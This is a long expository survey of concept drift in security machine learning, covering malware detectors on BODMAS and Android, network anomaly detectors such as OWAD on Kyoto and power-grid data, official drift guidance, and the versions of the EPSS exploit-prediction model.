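An ordinary output layer can be highly confident far from its training data, so their networks used one with several competing output units for each class. These units tended to give similar outputs only near the training examples, and a class's score was lower when their outputs differed. With two units, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

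The share of files with very low confidence rose by about one percentage point a quarter, while the share with very high confidence fell by about four. Harang and Ducau concluded that most of the drift came from familiar malware disappearing rather than from new malware. However, about 70% of the files were benign, so changes in benign software could explain part of both trends. They had not yet studied how these changes in confidence related to accuracy.

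The January 2017 network's training data contained no WannaCry, a ransomware program that spread widely that May, but the network made high-confidence predictions for 56% of WannaCry files and detected over 99.9% of those. For HWorld, another family missing from the training data, it made high-confidence predictions for only 2.75% of files. How quickly a model becomes outdated therefore depends on how much new malware has in common with old malware.

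*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much sharper decline on BODMAS, a collection of timestamped Windows files from 2019 and 2020. It trained gradient-boosted decision trees on files up to September 2019 and tested them on each of the next twelve months. The trees used static features, such as a file's size and the functions it imports. Their F1 score held up for about eight months, then fell sharply, and over the whole year it dropped from 0.975 to 0.91.

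New malware families caused only part of this decline. In the final month, families absent from the training data made up 15% of the malware, and the trees missed 27% of those samples. They also missed 15% of the malware from families they had trained on, up from 4% in the first month. Because the known families were much more common, they accounted for about three quarters of all the misses, which a team that labelled only new families would not have addressed.

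Saul and colleagues then retrained the trees every month, each time adding labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, about 66 files on average. Retraining raised average recall over the year from 93.6% to 95.8% and average F1 from 0.966 to 0.978. These averages understate the recovery, since most of the unretrained trees' loss in accuracy came in the last few months.

In the BODMAS study, choosing files at random worked about as well as more complex methods. With HCC, by contrast, the choice of apps made a clear difference. One possible reason is that changed versions of common families caused most of the misses on BODMAS, and even a small random sample will contain some of those. Random selection would be less likely to find a rare new family.

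### Tracking changes in a model's rules

EMBER2024 is a newer collection of Windows files, and its creators suggest that its latest set of features resists drift from small changes over time. Kalný and colleagues used it to test whether changes in a model's rules warn of falling accuracy. For each period, they trained new decision trees to separate each of six malware families from either goodware or another family. Decision trees are easy to convert into rules, such as "if the file has high entropy and imports a certain library, it belongs to this family".

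They then measured how much the rules relied on each feature. Suppose one rule has two conditions, one on entropy and one on an import, and a second rule has only one, on entropy. Entropy gets 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 points and the import gets 0.5, so their shares are 75% and 25%. If the shares are 30% and 70% two months later, the tree is separating the same classes in a different way.

The most reliable method used two-month periods and measured the correlation between the old shares and the new ones. It was the only method whose drift signal correlated positively with accuracy loss for every pair of families. However, none of the methods, including alternatives such as Transcendent, was best for all pairs. The method cannot give a warning before labels arrive, because each new tree needs labelled files from its own period. Its main benefit is that analysts can see which features have become more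 or less important.

### Trident

Another way to reduce retraining is to use evidence that changes more slowly. Attackers can easily change a file's size or add unused code, but finding a new way to hide files or make malware start when the computer does is harder. Saul and colleagues' system, Trident, therefore adds records of what a program does in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files.

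The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, the sandbox reports of 4,307 malicious files from the first month of BODMAS. For each file, the model identified suspicious behaviour and wrote rules to detect it, producing 13,998 rules. A separate program ran these rules on the files from that month and kept only the rules that worked, matched the file they came from and matched none of 7,006 benign files. The researchers grouped the remaining 8,648 rules into 2,396 clusters because many described the same behaviour.

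The check on benign files was necessary because the language model alone raised too many false alarms. In a sample of 1,000 files, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign files. It classified one benign program as malicious partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. A rule based on that behaviour matched 158 of the 7,006 benign files, so the check discarded it.

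Trident combines up to three verdicts by majority vote. The first comes from the decision trees and the second from the rules, which return "benign" if no rule matches, "malicious" if more than six clusters match, and "uncertain" otherwise. If these two verdicts disagree, the language model gives a third based on the sandbox report. If the rules return "uncertain" and the other two verdicts conflict, Trident uses the decision trees' score, as happened for 1.2% of the files.

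| Detector on BODMAS | Recall | F1 | False alarms on goodware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, never retrained | 93.6% | 0.966 | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.978 | 0.08% |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain files | 93.6% | 0.966 | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.982 | 0.03% |

Trident's F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, without any new labels. Its rules helped, for example, with a file from the Fynloski family, which first appeared in January 2020. The decision trees gave the file a malware score of only 0.36, but several rules matched it because it shared behaviour with three older families.

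The rules do badly when the sandbox report has little in it. Some malware detects the sandbox and does nothing, and some crashes before it does any harm. The decision trees can still classify these files. Running a file can also take five minutes or more, so a company would need a faster method for the easy cases.

Gemini 3's knowledge cutoff also weakens the comparison with retraining, because it is January 2025, more than four years after the last file in BODMAS. The model's training data may have included some of the test files, or information about which techniques remained common after 2019. To check this, Saul and colleagues collected malware from 2026, wrote new rules from 4,307 of the files and tested them on the other 589. The new rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% caught on BODMAS. This is good evidence that the rules do not depend on memorised files. But the researchers did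 not report testing them on files from later months, so the experiment does not show how long rules remain effective when the language model has not been trained on data from the period that follows.

### New features and noisy labels

New software contains features, such as functions and web addresses, that no earlier file contained. A team retraining a detector can keep its original list of features or choose a new one each time. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the two options on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They retrained a neural network every month on the previous three months of apps, all correctly labeled. One version always used 20,000 features chosen in early 2015, and the other used 20,000 chosen anew each month.

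The two versions had almost the same F1 throughout, though the one with the fixed feature list did slightly better in the later years. Over the whole period, the total number of features grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app, but they were enough to separate malware from goodware once the model had learned new weights for them. Updating the features also made little difference on Windows files from 2017 and 2018.

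The researchers then tested DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself using labels from its own models. Its F1 was about 0.6 to 0.7 with these labels and over 0.8 when the researchers supplied correct ones. Updating the features made almost no difference with correct labels, but improved F1 with the detector's own labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that new features may help when labels are noisy, and call for more research.

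Their main finding does not always hold. Ceschin and colleagues, whose work Kalný and colleagues summarise, improved F1 by 22% on one Android collection and 9% on another by updating the features as well as the classifier. A team can find out whether updating the features helps on its own data by training one version with updated features and one without, then testing both on the latest month.

DroidEvolver's low scores show the risk of training a model on its own labels. If the detector labels a new malware family as goodware, the update makes it more confident in that mistake, and its next labels contain more of the same errors. Retraining a network anomaly detector on unchecked traffic carries a similar risk.

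Labels from antivirus scanners can cause the same problem when a team uses them too early, because the model then learns to accept malware that the scanners do not yet recognise. Waiting gives more reliable labels but an older training set, so a team may want to use malware labels immediately and hold back goodware labels until it has rescanned the files. This makes the newest part of the training data mostly malicious, which can increase false alarms. Attackers can also try to influence the retraining data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied this threat.

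### Testing an update before release

An update can improve a detector's average performance and still make it miss malware that it used to catch. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, call this security regression. They measure it with the negative flip rate:

negative flip rate = files the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong / all files

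Suppose a team has 1,000 old malicious apps, of which the old model detects 900 and the new model detects 920. The new model catches 60 of the 100 apps that the old model missed, but it misses 40 of the 900 that the old model caught, so the negative flip rate is 4% (40 of 1,000). Those 40 apps matter because attackers reuse old malware, often with small changes so that antivirus software can't recognise it as an exact copy.

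Security regression differs from forgetting, which is a fall in a model's average performance on old data. Forgetting is a particular danger when a team trains only on new files, but training on everything is often impractical because the testing organisation AV-TEST records about 450,000 new malicious programs a day. A common remedy is replay, in which the team stores a selection of old files and adds them to the training data for each update. MADAR, a replay method for malware, stores both typical and unusual files to keep rare variants in the training data. Other methods store no old files and instead penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

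These remedies reduce forgetting, but an updated detector can still miss malware that the old one caught. Ghiani and colleagues tested five of them on three Android collections and found that updated detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously detected. The researchers then added a training penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on files the old model had classified correctly. This roughly halved these misses in their tests, and detection stayed competitive in most cases. Such a penalty must be weak enough that the model can still change its outdated verdicts.

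A team can also use the negative flip rate on benign programs to test a retrained model before release. Suppose the old and new models each flag 100 of 100,000 benign programs, but 60 of the new model's false alarms are on programs that the old one accepted. The false-alarm rate has not changed, yet 60 programs that customers could use before the update would no longer run. The team should also set the alarm threshold again after every retraining, because the new model's scores may be higher or lower overall. With the old threshold, the number of false alarms could jump even if the new model ranks files better.

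A team can require a new model to pass three checks: better results on the most recent month of labelled data, few misses on stored malware that the old model detected, and few new alarms on common benign software. It can then release the model to a small share of customers and compare its alarm rate with the old model's before releasing it to the rest. If the rate jumps, the team can restore the old model within minutes. The old model will still miss the malware it missed before, so the team has to find out what went wrong and retrain.

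## Network anomaly detectors when normal behaviour changes

Unlike a malware detector, a network anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity, such as everyday traffic, logins and log entries, and raises an alarm when something looks different. New kinds of attack do not make it outdated, because it was not trained on the old ones. But Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that changes in normal behaviour affect such a detector more than other detectors.

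### How a detector scores departures from normal

The simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the values usually vary. The score of a new value is its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

score = (new value − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a company's nightly backups average 20 GB with a standard deviation of 2 GB, and the detector raises an alarm at a score of 3. A backup of 23 GB scores 1.5 and passes. A backup of 30 GB scores 5 and sets off an alarm. An attacker might be copying files along with the backup.

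Neural networks can learn baselines for activity that a single average cannot describe. KitNET, a detector for network traffic, uses several autoencoders, which, like CADE's, compress and reconstruct their inputs. They learn only from normal traffic, so they reconstruct unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. DeepLog, which monitors system logs, predicts each log entry from the entries before it and raises an alarm if the actual entry is not among its nine most likely predictions. Another detector, GLGV, learns which users normally log in to which machines. For configurations, the baseline can be a saved list of settings, and any difference from it triggers an alarm.

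Han and colleagues found that the scores from such detectors are poorly calibrated and only rank events from more to less normal, so they do not give the probability that an alarm is right.

### Two errors from an outdated baseline

Suppose the company migrates to a new storage system and its nightly backups grow to 40 GB. Each backup then scores (40 − 20) / 2 = 10, so the detector raises an extreme alarm every night even though the backups are working properly. Analysts may start to ignore these alarms and could then miss a real theft.

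The team could have the detector recalculate the average and standard deviation from the last 30 nights. The first 40 GB night still scores 10, but the second scores about 4.7, the third 3.5 and the fourth 2.8, so the alarms stop after three nights. They would stop just as soon if the extra 20 GB were stolen data. The detector also becomes less sensitive during the transition. After 15 nights, half the window is old backups and half is new ones, the standard deviation has grown to about 10, and even a 60 GB night would score only 2.9.

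An outdated baseline can also make a detector miss activity that is no longer legitimate. Suppose an employee in finance logs in to the payroll server every day and then moves to sales. If nobody removes the old permission, the login still works, and the detector has learned to treat it as normal. An attacker who steals the employee's password can then read the payroll data without setting off an alarm.

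Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. One user account had authorised logins to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. A baseline that listed the third week's destinations would still accept logins to at least 320 destinations that the account no longer used in the fifth week.

### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

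Many tests of anomaly detectors use only a few days of traffic, which is too short a period for much to change. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) uses traffic from November 2006 to December 2015. The traffic comes from Kyoto University's 348 honeypots, which are decoy machines that imitate ordinary computers to attract attackers. Each connection has 14 features, including its duration, the type of service and the number of bytes sent.

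They trained eleven detectors on traffic from 2006–2010, then tested them on other traffic from the same years and on traffic from 2011–2013 and 2014–2015. The table shows results for six of the detectors. Each percentage is the chance that the detector gave a random attack connection a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | What makes a connection suspicious | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
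|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | Distance from the centre of the training traffic, as a neural network represents it | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| Local outlier factor | Few similar connections nearby | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | Few random splits needed to separate it from the rest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| COPOD | Extreme feature values | 85.6% | 54.2% | 50.4% |
| BERT, a small language model | Hidden features that are hard to predict from the others | 84.5% | 86.1% | 28.2% |
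| Autoencoder | Large reconstruction error | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |

In 2014–2015, no detector did noticeably better than guessing, and most did much worse. The autoencoder's 20% means that it scored normal connections as more suspicious than attacks in four out of five comparisons. A team could get 80% by reversing the scores, but it would need labels to know that they were backwards.

Dragoi and colleagues traced the collapse to two changes. Normal traffic in 2014–2015 was very different from normal traffic in the training years, and the new attack traffic resembled the old normal traffic. One likely cause is the growth of traffic from DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Using the same collection, Han and colleagues found that the share of connections using UDP, the protocol that carries most DNS requests,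 rose from under 0.2% in 2011–2013 to over 85% in 2014–2015.

These results probably exaggerate what would happen in an office network, because the "normal" traffic of a honeypot, or decoy machine, is unlike that of people at work. A honeypot makes no connections of its own, so nearly everything that reaches it is unsolicited. Attacks make up 89.5% of the connections in the collection, though this proportion does not itself affect the percentages in the table. The scores on traffic from the training years are still a useful warning, because researchers usually test such detectors on traffic from the same period as the training data.

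Dragoi and colleagues also tried to keep a detector accurate for longer without newer data. They trained the BERT model on one year at a time from 2006 to 2010. At each step, a fresh copy learned both from the new year's traffic and from the previous copy's predictions, a technique called distillation. On traffic from 2011 to 2015, the final model scored over 3% higher on average than models trained on all the years at once or updated year by year, a small gain compared with the losses in the table.

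### Updating the baseline with few labels

Han and colleagues designed OWAD, a four-step system for detecting changes in normal behaviour and updating a detector with limited help from analysts.

1. It rescales the detector's outputs. An event's new score is the share of known normal events that looked less normal to the detector. If ten normal events have outputs of 0.90, 0.91 and so on up to 0.99, a new event at 0.92 gets 0.2 and one at 0.99 gets 0.9. Han and colleagues call this calibration, but the result is a rank among normal events, much like Transcendent's credibility, and does not estimate the chance that a verdict is right.
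2. It compares the rescaled scores of old and new events. A permutation test, the shuffling method described for drift tests in the previous section, checks whether chance could explain the difference.
3. If it finds a change, it selects new events for analysts to label. It looks for a mixture of many old events and few new ones whose scores match the current distribution. Analysts check the new events and remove any attacks, while OWAD discards old events that no longer fit.
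4. It retrains the detector on the remaining events. A penalty discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for old behaviour that is still normal.

The test detected a real change in network traffic and another in system logs, but it missed both without the rescaling.

Han and colleagues evaluated the system on the Kyoto traffic, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer and 58 days of logins from Los Alamos. The table shows results on the supercomputer logs. Each method updated DeepLog once, using labels for at most 30% of the new logs from the first test period. The results are from the third test period, so they show how well that one update lasted.

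| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 6,585 | 39 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new logs | 6,213 | 28 | 0.43 |
| Transcendent, adapted to anomaly detection | 3,237 | 106 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 2,519 | 35 | 0.65 |

OWAD removed more than half of the false alarms without missing more anomalies. Ordinary retraining hardly helped, perhaps because it gave the outdated logs as much influence as the new ones. Waiting until the second period to update also gave a worse result, with an F1 score below 0.45 in the third period. Han and colleagues suggest that a detector is harder to repair once the change in normal behaviour has grown.

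For the Kyoto traffic, labelling 10% of the new connections, about 5,000 once a year, was enough. Some other methods matched or beat OWAD when analysts labelled nearly everything, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer labels. Smaller differences in the results may not be reliable, because the paper gives OWAD's F1 score on the first period of logs as 0.82 in one table and 0.89 in another, under what appear to be the same conditions.

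### A trial on a power grid

Han and colleagues also tried OWAD with a large electricity company in China. They collected tens of millions of log entries from more than 20 devices between October 2021 and February 2022, and had an analyst check the alarms. The table gives the number of false alarms on three of the devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
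|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | – |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed over 90% of the false alarms on devices B and C. It took little labelling work, and for one device an operator checked about 200 log entries in half an hour. Device A's false alarms rose more than fivefold, but OWAD's test found no change on that device, so it got no update.

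The trial measured only false alarms, because nobody knew which attacks, if any, had taken place. A detector that accepted everything would have raised no false alarms, so these figures cannot show whether the updated detectors would still have caught an intruder.

### Features that change more slowly

A detector may need fewer updates if its features are chosen to stay useful for longer. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) applies this idea to internet access networks, where users' habits keep changing. It treats the network as a graph, with computers as points and their connections as links. Community metrics describe groups of computers that communicate mostly with each other. The paper's premise is that attacks disturb these groups differently from the varied activity of legitimate users. Spectral metrics summarise the overall pattern of links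 using the eigenvalues of a matrix. The paper combines both kinds of metric with measures of how stable each feature is over time.

Han and colleagues offer some support for this approach. The Los Alamos login data was the most stable of their three collections, and they attribute this stability to features taken from the graph of users and machines. But the data covered only 58 days, while the Kyoto collection covered ten years, so the short period may explain much of the stability. They caution that robust features can slow a detector's ageing but not prevent it. A merger, for example, would change which groups of computers communicate as well as how much traffic they send.

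### Official advice on drift

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. The document, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also published, includes a chapter on drift. The agencies give three examples of causes:

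- A change in the systems that supply the data, such as a switch from miles to kilometres.
- Data of a kind the model has never seen, such as a new type of malware.
- A change in how inputs relate to the correct outputs. After a merger, for instance, employees may use data in new ways that a model mistakes for a threat.

The right response depends on the cause. If the backup program in the earlier example started reporting megabytes instead of gigabytes, the figure for a normal night would go from 20 to 20,000 and score 9,990. The team should correct the units, because retraining would build the fault into the baseline. After a merger, the team needs a new baseline, but it first has to find out which of the new access patterns the company has approved.

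The agencies advise operators to monitor inputs and outputs, use statistical tests to compare current data with the training data, and retrain regularly on recent data after correcting errors in it. For high-stakes uses, they recommend continuous monitoring. They leave each organisation to choose which statistical test to use and how often to check.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

The guidance also includes a rule for telling drift from data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data to corrupt a model. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

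The power-grid trial only partly fits this rule. Device B changed gradually because the number of users and their use of a file-transfer service had changed. Device C changed suddenly because a system update altered the order in which it started its services, and its false alarms rose from 68 to over 3,000. Two of the agencies' own examples of drift, a change of units and a merger, can also be abrupt.

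Attackers can also avoid detection by increasing their theft slowly. Suppose the backup detector recalculates its baseline from the last 30 nights, and an attacker steals 0.2 GB more each night. The baseline average rises too, staying about 3.1 GB behind the current night's traffic, while the steady increase raises the standard deviation to about 2.6 GB. The nightly score therefore averages no more than about 1.2, below the alarm threshold of 3. After 100 nights, the attacker is taking 20 GB a night, as much as the original backup.

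The rule also leaves out how common each cause is. If updates and migrations cause 50 sudden changes a year on a network and an attack causes one, only one sudden change in 51 comes from an attack, even though every attack is sudden.

An abrupt change is still a good reason to investigate before retraining. The quickest check is to look at the record of updates, migrations and staff changes. Han and colleagues recommend testing for drift after such events as well as at regular intervals. To catch slow changes, a team can keep a fixed reference period, as Alharbi and Syed plan to do for Windows files.

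### Unsettled thresholds

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since examined how organisations monitor AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They focused on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of machine learning.

Workshop participants reported difficulty detecting drift and falling performance, and one asked how to tell when a model becomes stale. They also saw a need for agreed baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. Late or missing ground truth is another obstacle. The publication lists these problems but does not set a standard for solving them, so an organisation following the 2025 guidance still has to choose its own measures and limits.

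### The population stability index

One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how a feature's values were distributed in two periods. A team divides the values into bins and calculates the share of events in each bin:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose half of all logins used to come from the office and half from elsewhere, and the shares are now 70% and 30%. The office adds 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.067 to the PSI, and the other locations add −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.102, for a total of about 0.17. If the shares had not changed, the PSI would be zero.

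A PSI below 0.1 conventionally counts as a small change, and one above 0.25 as a large change. The jump in DNS traffic at Kyoto, from 4% to 37%, gives a PSI of about 0.87 if all other traffic goes into a second bin. The formula is undefined if a bin is empty in either period, so teams usually add a small constant to every share.

The index needs no labels, but it measures only how much a feature has changed, which can differ greatly from the effect on the detector. Dragoi and colleagues calculated the same quantity, which they called the Jeffreys divergence, for features of the Kyoto traffic. The type of service and the number of bytes sent changed greatly in 2014–2015, when the detectors failed, but another feature changed greatly in other years. The researchers concluded that such comparisons are a poor way to predict a detector's performance on new data.

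The population stability index (PSI) usually measures change in one feature at a time, so it can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half of all logins happen at night and half come from administrators, with no connection between the two. If administrators later make all the night logins and none of the day logins, each feature is still split 50/50. The PSI for each is therefore zero, even though night logins by other users and day logins by administrators have disappeared.

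### When the same activity changes meaning

Monitoring the detector's outputs, as OWAD does, can reveal some changes in combinations of features, and it ignores changes that do not affect the scores. But neither method can detect the drift described in the first section, where the inputs stay the same and only their meaning changes.

Suppose the employee who moved from finance to sales used to log in to the payroll server 50 times a week, and an attacker with the stolen password now does so equally often, at the same hours and from the same computer. Every PSI is zero and the detector's scores are unchanged, even though none of the 50 logins are legitimate any more.

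Han and colleagues aim to handle this kind of drift, a change in what counts as normal activity, but acknowledge that a team cannot observe it directly. OWAD instead tests for a change in the detector's outputs, and would not flag the payroll logins.

The missing information is in the company's staff and permission records. Comparing each week's logins with an up-to-date list of who may use which system would reveal all 50 without an analyst labelling them. When a permission ends, the team can block the access immediately and remove the old logins from the training data, so the next baseline does not treat them as normal.

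## Exploit prediction with daily scores and periodic retraining

Companies know of more flaws in their software than they can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky et al., 2023) cites research showing that the typical company fixes about 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps security teams choose which to fix first by estimating the probability that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, publishes free EPSS scores for the entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

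The makers recalculate the scores every day but have replaced the model only four times since daily publication began in January 2021, so a new score can come from an old model.

### Fresh inputs and old weights

Each day the system collects new facts about each vulnerability, such as whether anyone has published code that exploits it. A new fact can change the score at once. How much the score changes depends on what the model learned in training, which stays the same until its developers retrain it.

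The first version shows this most clearly, because Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) published its whole formula in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*. It is a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid function, like the simplest malware detector. They fitted it to 25,159 vulnerabilities published between June 2016 and June 2018, and it estimated the chance of exploitation within a year of publication. Take a Microsoft vulnerability that lets a remote attacker run code and has three references in its CVE entry:

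| Part of the formula | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constant | −6.18 |
| Microsoft product | +2.44 |
| Code execution | +0.57 |
| Remote attack | +0.23 |
| Three references, 1.01 × ln(1 + 3) | +1.40 |
| Total (z) | −1.54 |

A z of −1.54 gives a score of 18%. If someone publishes exploit code, the formula adds 1.50 and the score rises to 49%.

Suppose this happened in 2021, and that by then people published so much exploit code that it no longer helped to predict attacks. The score should have stayed near 18%. Although its input was only a day old, the formula would still have raised the score to 49%, because its weight for published code came from vulnerabilities of 2016–2018, which were exploited more often when exploit code had been published.

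Later versions use decision trees instead of a list of weights, but the trees also stay fixed after training. The third version, V3, takes the vulnerability's age in days as an input, but not the time since the model was trained.

Daily recalculation does not guarantee fresh inputs either. When the makers built V4, they removed several sources that had stopped updating.

### From a spreadsheet formula to V5

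| Version | Scores from | Model | Training data | Test period | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | January 2021 | Logistic regression, 16 variables | Vulnerabilities published June 2016–June 2018 | Retested with V3, December 2022 | An open formula that fits in a spreadsheet |
| V2 | February 2022 | Gradient-boosted trees, 1,164 variables | Not given in the release post | Retested with V3, December 2022 | Better accuracy, and a 30-day forecast to suit patching cycles |
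| V3 | March 2023 | Gradient-boosted trees, 1,477 variables | November 2021–October 2022 | December 2022 | Users wanted higher precision |
| V4 | March 2025 | Not given in the release post | Not given | 30 days, dates not given | V3 had lost some accuracy, and new data was available |
| V5 | June 2026 | Not given in the announcement | Not given | 4 May 2026 | Better ranking and calibration |

V1 covered only the first year after a vulnerability's publication. Cyentia's *EPSS version 2 is out!* (2022) gives this as a reason for V2's 30-day forecast, noting that attackers were still exploiting vulnerabilities from 2012. However, V2 scored only published vulnerabilities, whereas anyone could use V1's formula to score an undisclosed one.

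There is little evidence on how fast these models age. V3's published results describe a model whose newest training data was one month old, but that data was more than 28 months old by the time V4 replaced it. *Introducing EPSS v4*, written by Jacobs, whose company Empirical Security now develops the model, reports that V3's accuracy had "slowly and just slightly degraded" over two years but gives no figures.

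Tests of different training periods for V3 also suggest slow drift. Jacobs and colleagues tried six months, one year, two years and three years of data, and none did much better than the others. EPSS may age more slowly than the Android detectors did because its daily inputs include direct signs of attackers' interest, such as new exploit code.

Empirical Security (2026) announced V5 on 13 May 2026, with release planned for 15 June. The release seems to have gone ahead as planned, since the company's technical documentation, *EPSS Models*, now lists V5 beside V4 and V3, and scores jumped that day. *CVE-2026-5839*, a page on the independent score tracker cvelogic, shows that vulnerability's score staying at 0.03% from 9 April until it rose to 0.20% on 15 June. The tracker's pages for *CVE-2026-5613* and *CVE-2026-5213* show rises from 0.09% to 0.69% and from 0.04% to 0.71% on the same day.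 New inputs could explain one such jump, but several on the release date suggest that the new model caused them. The day before, each of these vulnerabilities had an up-to-date score from a model released 15 months earlier.

Users may not notice which model they are using. In April 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, still described V3 as the current model, a year after V4 replaced it.

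A new version can also disrupt a team's patching rules. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) warns that model updates can make scores volatile. A team that patched everything scoring over 0.5% would have had to add two of the three vulnerabilities above to its patch list overnight. On the December 2022 data, the threshold with the best F1 was 0.16 for V2 and 0.36 for V3. Teams therefore need to reset their thresholds with each version, as they do after retraining a malware detector.

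### Efficiency and coverage

EPSS uses the terms "efficiency" for precision and "coverage" for recall. Efficiency is the share of patched vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the team had patched. A third measure, effort, is the share of all vulnerabilities that the team would patch under a given rule.

Suppose there are 10,000 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 400 of them in the next 30 days. A team patches 500, including 300 of the 400. Its efficiency is 60%, its coverage is 75% and its effort is 5%.

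Jacobs and colleagues used exploitation recorded in December 2022 to compare several patching rules. CVSS, the most common alternative to EPSS, rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. CISA publishes the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list.

| Patch everything with | Effort | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| V2 score of 0.037 or more | about 15% | 18.5% | 69.9% |
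| V3 score, threshold set for the same effort | about 15% | 24.1% | 90.4% |
| V3 score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| An entry on the KEV list | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

For the same effort, V3 covered nearly three times as many exploited vulnerabilities as CVSS. The two V3 rows show the tradeoff between thresholds. With the lower one, a team patches most of the exploited vulnerabilities, but three out of four of its patches go to vulnerabilities with no recorded exploitation that month.

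These figures count every vulnerability in the catalogue once. A company uses only some of the affected products, so its own efficiency and coverage could be quite different.

### What V5's 23% improvement measures

Empirical Security, which makes V5, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that V4 scored 0.514 on 4 May 2026 and V5 scored 0.633 on the same data. The difference of 0.119 is 23% of V4's score, but this does not mean that V5 finds 23% more exploited vulnerabilities.

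The announcement describes a metric that gives a model a higher score for ranking exploited vulnerabilities above others, but does not name it. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. This description fits the area under the precision–recall curve, which the developers used for earlier versions. That area is the average efficiency over all levels of coverage, calculated by lowering the threshold step by step. A random ranking scores the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which is small, whereas it would score 0.5 on the more familiar ranking measure used for malware detectors.

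The test period is unclear. The press release gave the 23% figure on 13 May, nine days after the test date of 4 May, so the test cannot have covered the 30 days after that date. The developers may have used an earlier set of scores or a shorter period.

V5 scored 0.633 on this kind of measure, and V3 scored 0.779 in December 2022. These scores don't show which model is better, because the two tests used different vulnerabilities and different records of exploitation.

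The 23% also doesn't measure how much retraining helped, because the developers changed the modelling method, the exploit-code data and the calibration too, and V4 was over a year old when they compared it with the new model. Retraining V4 on recent data without changing anything else would have separated the effect of its age from that of the new design. The same problem affects V3's reported 82% improvement over V2.

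### Checking the probabilities after 30 days

Ground truth for EPSS arrives sooner than for many security models because each forecast covers a fixed 30 days. Its developers can save the scores on 1 September and check their calibration on 1 October. If 1,000 vulnerabilities had an average score of 20%, about 200 should have been exploited. If 350 were, the scores were too low.

Jacobs and colleagues made this check for V3 on the December 2022 data and found a close match. They also report a Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.0162, which they call very low. About 4% of vulnerabilities had recorded exploitation that month, so a model that assigned a 4% probability to every vulnerability would have scored about 0.04. V3 clearly did better, though some of its advantage comes from ranking rather than calibration. The V4 post does not report whether V3's probabilities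 still matched outcomes after two years, which would be a more useful test of an ageing model.

Outsiders can save the scores but cannot fully repeat the check because they lack the outcome data. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), an independent comparison of scoring systems, notes that FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or code. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, objected to this in 2022 and said that even members of the EPSS working group had no access. It later corrected errors in its critique and revised it again after the group published answers to common questions. The makers defend the arrangement by saying that security companies contribute proprietary records, which lets the group publish the scores for free.

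### Exploitation that no sensor records

The exploitation data that EPSS learns from is incomplete. It comes from intrusion-detection systems and honeypots, most of which recognise attacks by signatures. If nobody has written a signature for a vulnerability, signature-based sensors record no exploitation of it, however often attackers use it.

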